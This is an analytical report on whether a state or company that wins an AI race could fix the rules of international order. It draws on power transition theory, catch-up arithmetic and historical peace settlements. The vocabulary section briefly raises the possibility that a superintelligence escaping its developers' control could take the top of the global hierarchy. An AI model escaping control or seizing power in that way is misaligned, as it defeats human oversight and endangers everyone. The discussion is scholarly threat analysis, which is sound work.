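# Could the Winner of an AI Race Fix the Rules of the International Order?

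## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Political scientists use the term "international order" for the settled rules and institutions under which states deal with one another on matters such as borders, trade, weapons and membership of international bodies. One such rule requires a trawler captain to get permission before fishing within 200 nautical miles of a foreign coast. Some strategists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that the first state or company to gain a decisive lead in AI could write the rules that other countries live under and then keep those rules in force. The best-known statements of this view come from the United States, with China as the rival.

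Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, set out a hopeful version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, builds quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition then uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a growing circle of countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Its increasingly isolated adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to fight a superior foe. Democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", Amodei wrote, and at best the outcome would be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left. He thought even a temporary advantage would be enough,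 but he cautioned that the plan would be very difficult to carry out and that he saw no strong reason to think AI by itself favours democracy or peace.

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether it should. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He did not explain what the winner would gain. His administration is more specific on its *AI Action Plan* page, where it says that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards" and gain in wealth and security.

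Even people who want the United States ahead disagree about what winning would mean. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. The company expects an ongoing contest over who shapes the rules. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

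### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work as well as capable humans. A single AGI system could draft a contract, find the fault in a chip design and plan a shipping schedule, whereas a chess program only plays chess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly higher standard, the level of the most competent humans. It cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have dropped quickly since then; many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

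Superintelligence is AI that is far more intelligent than humans. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap might be as large as the one between humans and frogs or fieldmice. A system would qualify if it worked out in a month what the world's physicists would need decades to find.

An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that feeds itself because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Suppose a model finds a better training method, its developers use the method to train a successor, and the successor finds the next improvement sooner. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. They also cite sceptics, who point out that even a brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a survey of expert views, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) explain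 that an intelligence explosion matters to a race because, if AI does most of the research, whoever has the better AI also improves faster, so any gap can only grow and a small lead becomes insurmountable. The "dominance doctrine" is their name for the belief that the first actor to reach that point will gain overwhelming power over all others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the two main terms for that power. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A state would have one if it could disable every rival's missiles, fleets and power grids in a night and suffer little in return. A singleton, his older term from 2005, is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues) that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.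 A world government that alone commanded armed forces would be a singleton. Because a decisive strategic advantage is only a capacity, a state might hold one for years without ever creating a singleton.

Scholars of international relations would see a singleton as a very deep break from the present condition of states, which they call anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above states. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn that anarchy into hierarchy, as Rendall and colleagues observe, but a superintelligence that escaped control might end up at the top of the hierarchy itself. Speaking of a winner therefore assumes alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues the goals its principals intend. The experts whom Amadori and colleagues group under the dominance doctrine make this assumption. Those who expect superintelligence to lead to human extinction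 largely share their forecast of how fast AI will advance but reject this assumption.

### Three grades of durability

The phrase "keep the rules in force" can mean three different things, and the claim is much easier to believe under some meanings than others.

Rules can outlast the government that wrote them, as a trade agreement does when the opposition wins the next election and leaves it in place. This is lock-in past the government, which is common and does not require AI.

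Rules may also outlast the lead of the state that did most to establish them, which this report calls lock-in past the lead. In 1884 a conference in Washington chose the Greenwich meridian as the zero of longitude, when Britain had the strongest navy and much of the world's shipping already used British charts. Britain has long since lost its naval supremacy, but longitude is still measured from Greenwich. This is an easy case because no country would gain much by moving the line. A rising power would have better reasons to want rules on territory or weapons changed.

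Permanent lock-in would mean rules that no later actor could overturn, however strong or determined it was. History cannot provide a confirmed example, because a rule that has stood for five hundred years may still fall next year. Past victories can therefore provide evidence about lock-in that outlasts the victor's lead, but the case for permanence has to rest on an argument about what AI changes.

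Scholars of international relations who write that a state "locks in" an order usually mean that the order will outlast the state's lead. G. John Ikenberry, the political scientist most closely associated with the phrase, describes a victorious state that expects its power to fade and builds institutions that will go on serving it afterwards. Writers on AGI often mean something permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power "and to sustain that position indefinitely". In Amadori and colleagues' description of the dominance doctrine, the winner is expected to maintain an "unassailable" world order. Amodei's "eternal" also suggests permanence, despite his hedges. Anthropic uses the phrase for something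 much smaller when it writes that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier capabilities. That is a technological lead of at most two years and not yet a set of rules, although in the company's hopeful scenario for 2028 the lead is still growing.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage by the size of the lead and leaves open how long it lasts, while Patell and Guest include duration in their definition. Anyone who argues for an advantage in Bostrom's sense and then draws conclusions from Patell and Guest's definition has assumed permanence without arguing for it. The source of the permanence also matters. The leader's superiority might never end, in which case nobody would find out whether its rules could last without it. Or the superiority might end while something else, such as institutions run by AI systems, goes on enforcing the rules.

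### The claim as five links

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), a commentator on education and AI, criticizes the argument that a Chinese lead in AI would let China dominate the democracies. He calls it an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating for an argument that states its first and last steps and leaves the audience to supply those in between. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects to the missing steps. The claim that a winner could fix the international order has the same gap, whichever country wins. With the missing steps filled in, that claim has five links.

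1. The lead lasts. The leading actor, meaning the state, bloc or company ahead in AI, stays ahead of the follower, its nearest rival, for long enough to use the advantage. It has to be a lead in something that matters, too. One country may own the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while another, as Bauschard points out, has AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals.

2. The lead overpowers rivals. Better AI has to turn into the ability to defeat or coerce other states, some of which have nuclear weapons. For that, Patell and Guest write, the leader would have to bring the harm it expects from retaliation below a disastrous level, and they think it far from clear that this is possible.

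3. Rivals do not stop it. Other governments can see a lead growing, and they may spy, sabotage or attack before it becomes decisive.

4. Power becomes rules. A state that can destroy its rivals does not thereby have their customs officers and judges applying its law. Amodei's answer is the bargain of carrot and stick. The Trump administration puts more weight on the market, where standards travel with the product.

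5. The rules stay in force, to whichever of the three grades of durability the speaker has in mind. Trouble could come from inside as well as outside: Amadori and colleagues note that a state which won an AI race might not be able to keep itself stable.

The administration's claim about global standards is the mildest version and requires less. A country can set technical standards by exporting its technology, without overpowering anyone. But those standards apply only in countries that buy the technology, and a rival with its own chips and models can keep its own standards. A country can impose rules on unwilling states only if every link in the chain holds.

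Requiring all five links to hold is demanding. If each has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that the first two both hold is 49%, and the chance that all five hold is about 17%. A person can therefore think each link more likely than not and still have good reason to think the conclusion unlikely. For an even chance overall, each link would need about an 87% chance of holding.

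In reality the links affect one another, so the right number to multiply for each link is its chance of holding given that the earlier ones have held. An intelligence explosion would raise several of these chances at once, since a leader whose advantage widens by itself is more likely to overpower rivals and to go on enforcing rules. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 50%, and each link has a 95% chance of holding if it happens and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each link still has a 70% chance on average, but the chance that the whole chain holds is about 40%, rather than the 17% found by multiplying the averages.

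Other connections between the links lower the chain's probability. Patell and Guest worry most that a lead that looks decisive, whether or not it is, may tempt adversaries into preventive attack, meaning force used to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. In Bauschard's image, Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a closing window. Success at the second link would then make failure at the third more likely. If rivals always held back when the lead was too weak to overpower them, and their restraint still averaged 70%, they would hold back only 57% of the time when the lead was strong enough, and the chain would fall to about 14%. Patell and Guest also point out that adversaries may expect an American advantage to be temporary, either because they would catch up or because they would find other strengths outside AI, and may then need less reassurance to hold back. Loud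 talk of permanent lock-in undermines that expectation and so makes lock-in harder to achieve.

A 70% chance for each link is compatible with a total anywhere from zero to 70%, depending on how the links affect one another. The 70% is itself made up, chosen because it is easy to multiply. There have been no past AI races in which to count how often a lead lasted or a rival struck first. The figure for the last link also depends heavily on the grade of durability. Someone who puts the first four links together at 24% might give the fifth a 90% chance for lock-in that outlasts the government and a 5% chance for permanent lock-in. Their answer to the whole question would be 22% for lock-in that outlasts the government and about 1% for permanent lock-in.

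## What power-transition theories say about victors and their rules

Political scientists were studying the last two links of the chain, the step from power to rules and the survival of those rules, long before anyone connected them with AI. Much of the modern work goes back to A. F. K. Organski's textbook *World Politics* (1958), which described the international system as a hierarchy. Many scholars at the time pictured several great powers that kept the peace by balancing one another. In Organski's account, which became known as power transition theory, one dominant state upholds an order that suits it, and the danger of a great war is highest when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. Rival or related theories followed in Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), George Modelski's *Long Cycles in World Politics* (1987) and Ikenberry's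 *After Victory* (2001). In this literature, "hegemony" means leadership by one state strong enough to set the main rules of the system.

These writers broadly agree that the victor in a great contest writes rules that suit it, but they disagree about what keeps those rules in place afterwards. Organski and Gilpin think the rules depend mainly on the continued superiority of the state behind them, and come under attack once that superiority ends. Keohane and Ikenberry think rules can outlast the victor's lead if other states consider them worth keeping. None of these writers gives a reason to expect the rules to last permanently.

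### What makes a state dominant

Organski's followers measure power by counting resources. Tammen, Kugler and colleagues (2000), in *Power Transitions*, define the dominant state as the one with the largest share of population, productivity and political capacity, by which they mean coherence and stability. Below it come the great powers, which include its potential rivals and share the work of maintaining the system, and then middle powers that matter mainly in their own regions. The three resources multiply:

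power = population × productivity × political capacity

Productivity here is output per person. Political capacity is usually a score around 1, higher for a government that raises more revenue than expected for its economy and lower for one that raises less. For example, one country might have 100 million people who each produce $60,000 a year, and a poorer country 400 million who each produce $12,000. If both governments score 1, the richer country has a power of 6 trillion and the poorer one 4.8 trillion, or 80% as much. If the poorer country's government could raise only half the expected revenue, its score would drop to 0.5 and its power to 40% of the richer country's. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates roughly add. A country whose population grows by 1% a year and productivity by 4% gains about 5% a year in power.

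Gilpin also starts from economic and military strength, but he adds prestige, meaning a reputation for strength that lets a state get its way without fighting. Prestige is hard to measure in advance because, in his view, other governments can count a rival's factories and divisions but know its power only after a test, above all in war. Modelski looks at who commands the oceans and leads in new industries, and so names Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain (twice) and the United States as successive world powers, each for roughly a century. Keohane uses economic criteria: control over raw materials, capital and markets, and an edge in making highly valued goods. Ikenberry cares less about where power comes from than about the sudden gap that a great war opens between the winner and everyone else.

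A lead in AI would count in any of these schemes only through its effects on something broader. If a country's AI proved theorems that no rival could prove, but the country's economic output, army and exports stayed the same, the country would not rank any higher under Organski's formula.

All five theorists also had mainly states in mind, whereas the claim about AI allows for a company as the winner. Gilpin uses "systemic change" for a new leader among actors of the same kind, and "systems change" for a new kind of leading actor, as when nation-states displaced the medieval order in Europe. A company that set rules for governments would be an example of systems change. He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Understanding change in times of crises*. They think AI could give corporations, non-governmental organisations and wealthy individuals a larger part in world politics,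 though they expect powerful states to remain influential. Past power transitions are a poor guide to that possibility, and Gilpin conceded that his field had given systems change little attention.

### When the victor writes the rules

Gilpin gives the most definite answer, that states rewrite the rules after a hegemonic war. He means a direct contest between the dominant state and its challengers, ultimately over who will govern the system. It draws in nearly every other state, and the parties fight with few limits on their methods. His examples include the war between Athens and Sparta, the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. Such a war leaves no doubt about how states rank. The peace treaty then redistributes territory, which he regards as the international equivalent of property, and serves as a constitution until the next great war. Modelski similarly argues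 that a global war about once a century determines the next world power.

Gilpin thinks rules come mainly from the power and interests of the strongest states, though they can have other sources, such as custom and common interest. He gives three possible supports for a dominant state's "right to rule": it won the last great war and can still enforce its will, it may provide benefits such as security or a working trade system, and other states may share its religion or ideology. He adds that the benefits and shared values usually matter little or not at all between states.

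In Organski's theory, the challenger is a state that grew strong after others had written the rules, so the existing order gives it less than its new power would seem to justify. It can write its own rules only if it overtakes the dominant state and wins the dispute or war that follows.

Victory does not always produce a new order. Gilpin points out that the winners may have exhausted themselves, and that about twenty years passed between the end of Britain's leadership and the start of America's. A victor may also choose not to build one. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry writes that the winner of a great war can dominate the other states, abandon them and go home, or turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept.

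If Gilpin is right about how states learn who is strongest, an AI lead that nobody had seen in use would be a weak basis for writing rules. The losers of 1945 knew they had lost. A government facing a rival with a superior but untested AI system could convince itself that the system would fail under attack, or that the rival would not dare to use it. The winner would then have to take the risk of demonstrating its power, or offer terms good enough that no government wanted to test that power.

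### How long a lead takes to close

Since Organski and Gilpin tie the rules to superiority, the durability of the rules depends first on the durability of the lead. The arithmetic is short. Let R be the leader's power divided by the follower's at the start, and suppose the leader grows at a steady rate g and the follower at a steady rate f. After t years the ratio between them is

R × e^((g − f) × t)

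The two are equal when this ratio is 1, and solving for t gives the time to parity:

t = ln(R) ÷ (f − g)

The time a follower needs to catch up is the natural logarithm of the lead, divided by the follower's growth advantage. With a 2-to-1 lead and an advantage of 3 percentage points a year, that is 0.693 ÷ 0.03, or about 23 years.

| Leader's initial lead | Follower gains 1 point a year | Follower gains 3 points a year | Follower gains 10 points a year |
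|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 41 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| 2 to 1 | 69 years | 23 years | 7 years |
| 10 to 1 | 230 years | 77 years | 23 years |
| 100 to 1 | 461 years | 154 years | 46 years |

(The formula assumes continuous growth. With yearly compounding at 5% for the follower and 2% for the leader, the 23 years become 24.)

How long a lead lasts depends far more on growth rates than on the size of the lead. If the challenger grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the leader, each doubling of the lead adds only 23 years, so a 100-to-1 lead lasts less than seven times as long as a 2-to-1 lead, despite being fifty times as large. If both sides grow at the same rate, a 2-to-1 lead stays at 2 to 1. If the leader grows 3 points faster, the lead reaches 4 to 1 after 23 years and never closes.

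Power transition researchers usually define parity as the period when the challenger has between 80% and 120% of the dominant state's power. A follower that starts at half the leader's power and grows 3 percentage points a year faster reaches parity after about 16 years and passes out of it after about 29. With the same growth advantage, a follower that starts at a hundredth of the leader's power reaches it after 146 years. Both spend about thirteen and a half years in this range, because the time needed to go from 80% to 120% depends only on the growth advantage. A slower challenger takes longer to reach this dangerous range and stays in it longer. With an advantage of 1 point a year, it stays for four decades.

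Steady growth is a strong assumption, especially over 154 years. Gilpin draws on the economist Harvey Leibenstein for an S-shaped path, in which a country grows slowly while it is poor, quickly while it borrows techniques from richer countries, and slowly again once it is urban and industrial. A follower therefore loses its growth advantage as it catches up. If it starts at half the leader's power with an advantage of 3 percentage points, and that advantage shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's power to its own, it needs about 26 years to reach 80% of the leader's power, compared with 16 at a steady rate. It never catches up completely. The formula can therefore underestimate the time a follower needs, and a leader could keep a small lead for a very long time without growing faster than a mature rival.

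A very large lead on the day of victory is therefore a weak argument that the winner of an AI race would stay ahead permanently. Such a lead could delay the follower from catching up, perhaps for a very long time. But anyone who claims the lead is permanent has to show that the follower will never again grow faster than the winner for long enough to close the gap. An intelligence explosion is one possible reason it never would.

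### What brings the rules down when they rest on power

In power transition theory, an order is in danger when a challenger has reached parity with the dominant state and also dislikes the rules. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler 1980) examines contests among the strongest powers over roughly the previous hundred years. Wars among the leading contenders came only when one was overtaking another, but only about half of the overtakings led to war. The theory needs dissatisfaction to explain why some overtakings are peaceful, because growth alone cannot, even though the publisher's summary presents the difference in growth between the dominant state and its challenger as the key to the theory. The usual example of a peaceful overtaking is the American rise past Britain. Britain gave way to American wishes in a Venezuelan border dispute in the 1890s and accepted American primacy in the Caribbean,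 and Gilpin sees these concessions as the beginnings of the alliance that fought two world wars.

So even in Organski's school, a dominant state can also protect its rules by keeping rising states content with them. Some of his followers have been very hopeful about this. According to its publisher, the research collected in *Parity and War* shows that "effective regime guidance by the United States can insure peace for the next century". In *The Continuation of History*, Lemke (1997) agreed that the end of the Cold War had greatly reduced the prospect of a major war, but he faulted optimists for tending to deny that new threats could emerge. Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991" is open to the same objection, unless AI can stop new challengers from growing.

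Gilpin offers the fullest account of why dominant states lose their position, and much of it concerns the expense of leadership. The leader defends the order in its own interest, so its allies have little reason to pay their share. As its rivals multiply, it must spend more to stay ahead of them. At home, growth slows as the gains from earlier innovations diminish, while citizens expect more private consumption and public services. The government then has to divide a slowly growing income between defence, consumption and investment, and neglecting any of them does damage later. His classic case is the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic, which led Europe in finance and industry. But defence against a growing number of enemies pushed up taxes on land, which raised the price of food, then wages, and then the price of Dutch exports.

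The burden varies a lot between leading states. Gilpin quotes an estimate that Britain, while policing a worldwide empire in the 1860s, spent less than £30 million a year on its forces, which, adjusted for prices, was 1 or 2% of average American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. He also admits that military costs have been less prone to outgrow national income in modern times. Rising cost is therefore only a tendency, and a technology that made policing the world cheap would weaken it.

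Diffusion is the other half of Gilpin's explanation. The techniques that made the leader strong spread to others through trade, investment, imitation and conquest. German tribes learned Roman military skills, and Mongol horsemen acquired Chinese metallurgy. Latecomers can adopt proven techniques without repeating the failed experiments, and they have less old equipment to protect. Gilpin argues that states can slow this process but not prevent it, whether the technology is nuclear energy, computers or Greek fire, the secret incendiary weapon of the Byzantine Empire. He adds that copying modern weapons requires an advanced economic and scientific base, although a barbarian army could copy a Roman formation with little industry. He and colleagues apply the argument to AI. They think one great power is unlikely to be able to monopolise a foolproof offensive weapon in the near term, because advanced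 technologies spread quickly, but they accept that such a monopoly would change their conclusions.

In the chapter *Hegemonic War and International Change* (1981), Gilpin argues that the ranking of states, the borders and the rules continue to favour the old leader after growth elsewhere has eroded its power. Reputation also lags behind real strength. His theory therefore allows a leader's rules to stay locked in after it loses its lead, perhaps for decades, but only until a correction, which he expects to come most often through war.

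Gilpin accepted that leading powers can recover. Imperial China went on innovating for centuries, Britain renewed itself several times, and the Byzantine Empire lasted a thousand years partly because it gave up provinces it could not afford to defend. His own forecast shows how hard it is to tell a decline from a bad decade. Writing around 1980, he described an extraordinary reversal in America's fortunes since 1945 and suggested in a footnote that the Soviet bloc seemed to have an advantage, because its governments could hold down consumption in favour of defence. Ten years after the book appeared, the Soviet Union was gone and the United States had no rival of its size. Gilpin said he was offering a framework, not predictions. But a government deciding whether to submit to an AI leader or wait for it to weaken would have to make a prediction, and it could easily be wrong by a generation.

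### Why rules might outlast the lead

Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* when many of his colleagues thought that American decline would cause the postwar trade and monetary rules to collapse. He agreed that a dominant state makes institutions easier to set up, but he denied that they need one to survive. He argued that institutions remain useful to their members because they provide information about other governments' conduct, make cheating easier to notice and save members from negotiating every bargain from scratch. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to build. When the leader weakens, the members may well keep mediocre rules to avoid the trouble of agreeing on new ones.

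One of Keohane's examples, the International Energy Agency, shows that states can still write new rules together when the leading state is past its peak. Oil-importing countries founded the agency in 1974, after an embargo had exposed their weakness. But Keohane confined his argument mostly to advanced market economies with many common interests, which limits how well it applies to an AI race. He did not claim that an institution would continue to constrain a bitter rival after the power behind it had gone.

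Ikenberry's *After Victory* deals more directly with victors. In the book, the winner expects its advantage to fade, and weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. Both sides can gain from a bargain in which the winner limits its own power, for instance by joining institutions that give the others a voice, and the others accept its order in return. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint.

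Whether a victor gains more from restraint or domination depends partly on how heavily it discounts future benefits. In an invented example, a victor that dominates gets 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years, until the others are strong enough to throw off its rules, while a victor that holds back gets 6 units a year for 60 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, restraint is the better choice, with a total value today of about 166 units, compared with 149 for domination. A more impatient government with a discount rate of 5% would prefer domination, which is then worth about 125 units, compared with 114 for restraint.

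If the victor believes its superiority will never end, it expects domination to bring 10 units a year forever and restraint to bring at most 6. At any discount rate, its only reasons to hold back are then conscience and the burden of coercion. A state convinced that AI had made it permanently superior would lack the main motive for restraint that Ikenberry describes. If it were wrong, it would have built an order that nobody else wanted to save. Its rivals can follow the same reasoning, so they would have grounds to distrust a promise of restraint from a government that talked of a permanent advantage.

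The strategy also limits the rules a victor can write. Because it needs consent, it has to leave others enough that they prefer the order to a fight. It may keep a favourable voting share or a currency that everyone uses, but these advantages fall well short of fixing the international order on its own terms.

*Power, order, and change in world politics*, which Ikenberry introduces, collects essays on Gilpin's book. David Lake's essay adds to the case for consent by observing that coercion is quite rare in world politics. He argues that states comply with the rules because the leader has authority, meaning that they regard its commands as legitimate. He thinks liberal states have led more successfully over the last two centuries because their constitutions restrain the abuse of power. Charles Kupchan argues in the same volume that each leading state also builds its own culture and political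 ideals into its order. If so, the next leader will probably want different rules even where the old ones work well, which counts against Keohane's optimism.

China's conduct partly supports each side. According to He and colleagues, China defends many existing institutions and has also tried, with only partial success, to create new ones. They would count it as a new order if China took over leadership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and had it lend without conditions, but not if the IMF only changed its voting shares. So far the strongest challenger is working within many rules it did not write, as Keohane and Ikenberry would expect. But Gilpin would reply that the real test has not yet come, because the United States still leads.

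### The objections

The harshest criticism of power transition theory comes from Lebow and Valentino (2009), who checked its main claims against the historical record in *Lost in transition* and found little support for any of them. They argue that hegemony has hardly ever existed in Europe or the wider world, and that no state has shaped the system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers for any extended period. They also find that transitions are remarkably rare, have mostly been peaceful, and seldom result from different rates of economic growth. In their account, war causes transitions more often than transitions cause war, and rising and dominant powers that fight each other do not fight mainly over the international order.

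If this is right, the winner of an AI race would have to do something that no victor has yet done, and supporters of the claim about AI could not argue that it would merely repeat past hegemons' success on a larger scale. The catch-up formula would still be mathematically correct, but it would describe only one of the ways in which leaders lose their place, and perhaps a minor one, since a lost war can close a 2-to-1 gap in a year.

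Part of the disagreement is about what "dominance" means. Power transition theorists do not require the dominant state to run the world alone. For Tammen and colleagues, the great powers share in maintaining the system and controlling how resources are allocated, so a dominant state that had to bargain with them would still fit the theory. This definition protects the theory from the objection that hegemony never existed, but only by making dominance much weaker than a singleton or a decisive strategic advantage. The history of dominant states that governed with partners is therefore of little use in judging what a state could do without them.

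DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, are more sympathetic. They apply the philosopher Imre Lakatos's test of whether changes to a theory lead to new predictions (progressive) or only protect it from contrary evidence (degenerating). They find the programme progressive on the whole. For example, they praise Lemke's extension of the theory to several hierarchies at once, which lets researchers look for the same pattern among regional powers as among the world's strongest states. But they see signs of degeneration in the explanations of when the wars start, who starts them and why.

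Those gaps are serious because a state that grows faster than its rival gains by waiting. It seems to have little reason to attack at parity when it could attack from a stronger position ten years later. The declining state has more reason to fight, and its best time to do so is well before parity. Organski first expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, but his later work with Kugler placed the wars after it had overtaken its rival. Without an agreed mechanism, the theory can identify a dangerous period but is little help in predicting what either government will do during it.

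Defenders have worked on some of these weak points. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, called the theory's logic compelling and its empirical support impressive, but they found its treatment of dissatisfaction inadequate and proposed a better way to define and measure it. This was important because inferring dissatisfaction from the fact that a state went to war explains nothing. *Power Transition Theory*, a general statement of the theory by Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, describes it as a probabilistic tool backed by large data sets and notes that it forecast the rise of China as early as 1958. Because the theory is probabilistic, some peaceful transitions would not refute it. The forecast about China is impressive, but it supports the theory's claims about population and growth, not any claim about whether China will want to replace the rules or will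 succeed if it tries.

Organski's theory also does not explain why a dominant state lets a challenger grow. In *Power transition in process*, Duan looks at how governments judge threats. A future challenger is hard to identify early, particularly if it is accommodating while it is weak, and a dominant state may become too sure of its position to manage other states' incentives well. An AI leader might have better intelligence than any earlier power and still struggle to tell which of a dozen accommodating countries will later challenge it.

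Researchers have begun to apply power transition theory to AI. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), posted in August on the American Political Science Association's preprint site, argues that scholars too often treat AI as a single capability or as a matter for one sector. It says power transition theory suits the subject better because AI could affect the demographic, economic and political inputs that make up national power in the theory. The paper is conceptual and has not been peer reviewed. It clarifies where AI might enter the formula, but the time to parity depends on whether AI adds more to the leader's growth or to the follower's, which only measurement can show.

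## What past victors managed to fix, and for how long

Four times since 1800, the winners of a great contest have had both a large advantage and a chance to write new rules: at Vienna in 1815, at Versailles in 1919, in 1945, and after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. These cases help test whether rules depend on the superiority of the states behind them, as Gilpin and Organski thought, or can outlive it. A fifth case is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. No other case comes as close to one state alone holding a decisive technology.

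### Four settlements

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia beat Napoleon together and dictated terms at Vienna. They had about 110 million inhabitants to France's 30 million, and the British navy was about as large as all the others combined. The victors redrew the map of Europe, put stronger neighbours around France, and agreed to meet whenever a crisis threatened the peace, a practice historians call the Concert of Europe. They also made concessions. France kept roughly its borders of 1790, although it had to pay 700 million francs and accept an occupying army. The occupiers left in 1818, two years early, and the victors then admitted France to their meetings. Britain gave back Java and most of the French colonies it had captured.

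No two great powers fought each other again until 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia over its advance into the Ottoman Empire. The wars that unified Italy and Germany between 1859 and 1871 then erased most of the Vienna borders in central Europe. The victors had also excluded Napoleon's family from power in France "for ever", but his nephew became emperor in 1852 and all four victors recognised him. Some of the smaller rules lasted much longer. The commission that the congress set up to keep the Rhine open to shipping still meets, and diplomats still follow a version of the congress's rules on rank.

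The victors of 1918 had a large economic lead over Germany. In 1913 the United States, Britain and France had produced about half of the world's manufactured goods, and Germany about 15%. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Germany lost 13% of its territory and all of its colonies. It could have only 100,000 soldiers and no air force, had to keep troops out of the Rhineland, and owed reparations that the Allies later set at 132 billion gold marks. The treaty also created the League of Nations, a permanent body meant to prevent war by collective action. The victors conceded little to Germany, which did not join the League until 1926, and made their main concessions to one another. France gave up its demand for a separate Rhineland state in return for an Anglo-American promise of defence, but the promise lapsed when the US Senate refused to approve the treaty.

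Germany announced in 1935 that it was rearming and sent troops into the Rhineland a year later. It had not yet overtaken its former enemies, and France still had the stronger army but chose not to use it. The rules set by the Treaty of Versailles failed while the victors were still stronger, because the states that could have enforced them had withdrawn or lost the will to fight. Europe was at war again twenty years after the treaty was signed.

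In 1945 the United States produced about half of the world's manufactured goods and held nearly two-thirds of its monetary gold. The United States and its allies agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and they founded the United Nations (UN) the next year. IMF members tied their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell foreign governments gold at $35 an ounce. In return, the United States accepted a veto in the UN Security Council for four other states, including the Soviet Union. It also let Western Europe keep barriers against American goods for years and gave it about $13 billion in aid under the Marshall Plan.

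The gold promise lasted until August 1971, when President Richard Nixon ended it because foreigners held far more dollars than the American gold reserve could cover. The UN Charter is still in force after 81 years. No amendment can take effect unless all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify it, so Britain and France still have their vetoes, while Germany, Japan and India have none, although each has a larger economy than either. The veto is a clear case of a rule outlasting the lead of some of the states it favors. But it was an easy rule to keep, because the states strong enough to break it are the ones that benefit from it.

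The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with about a quarter of world output and more than a third of the world's military spending. He and his colleagues count this as a shift in power as large as those that earlier came through war, and take hope from how peaceful it was. The United States wrote fewer new rules than in 1945 and mostly extended the institutions it already had. NATO, its military alliance, admitted former allies of the Soviet Union. The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with judges whose rulings the United States accepted as binding on itself. Washington also let Russia inherit the Soviet veto in the UN Security Council and supported China's entry into the WTO in 2001.

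Russia broke the rule against taking territory by force when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again on a far larger scale in 2022. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges. He and colleagues think America's relative decline appears inevitable and that President Trump's attempts to restore its position may speed up the decline.

In both 1971 and 2019, the leading state ended a rule that it had done the most to write, because the rule had become a burden. A victor can therefore fail to fix the rules because a later government of its own no longer wants them, as well as through the actions of challengers, which theories of power transition focus on.

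### The nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the arsenal was tiny. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official figures, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | American weapons, Department of Energy | American weapons, Gartner |
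|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The weapons were also weak by later standards. By the official count, the 170 bombs of 1949 had a combined yield of 4.19 megatons, less than a third that of a single device the United States tested in 1954.

Hardly anyone knew these numbers. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the main American law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The secrecy hid a weakness, but it also left the United States with no visible measure of its superiority to bargain with, apart from the memory of Hiroshima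 and Nagasaki.

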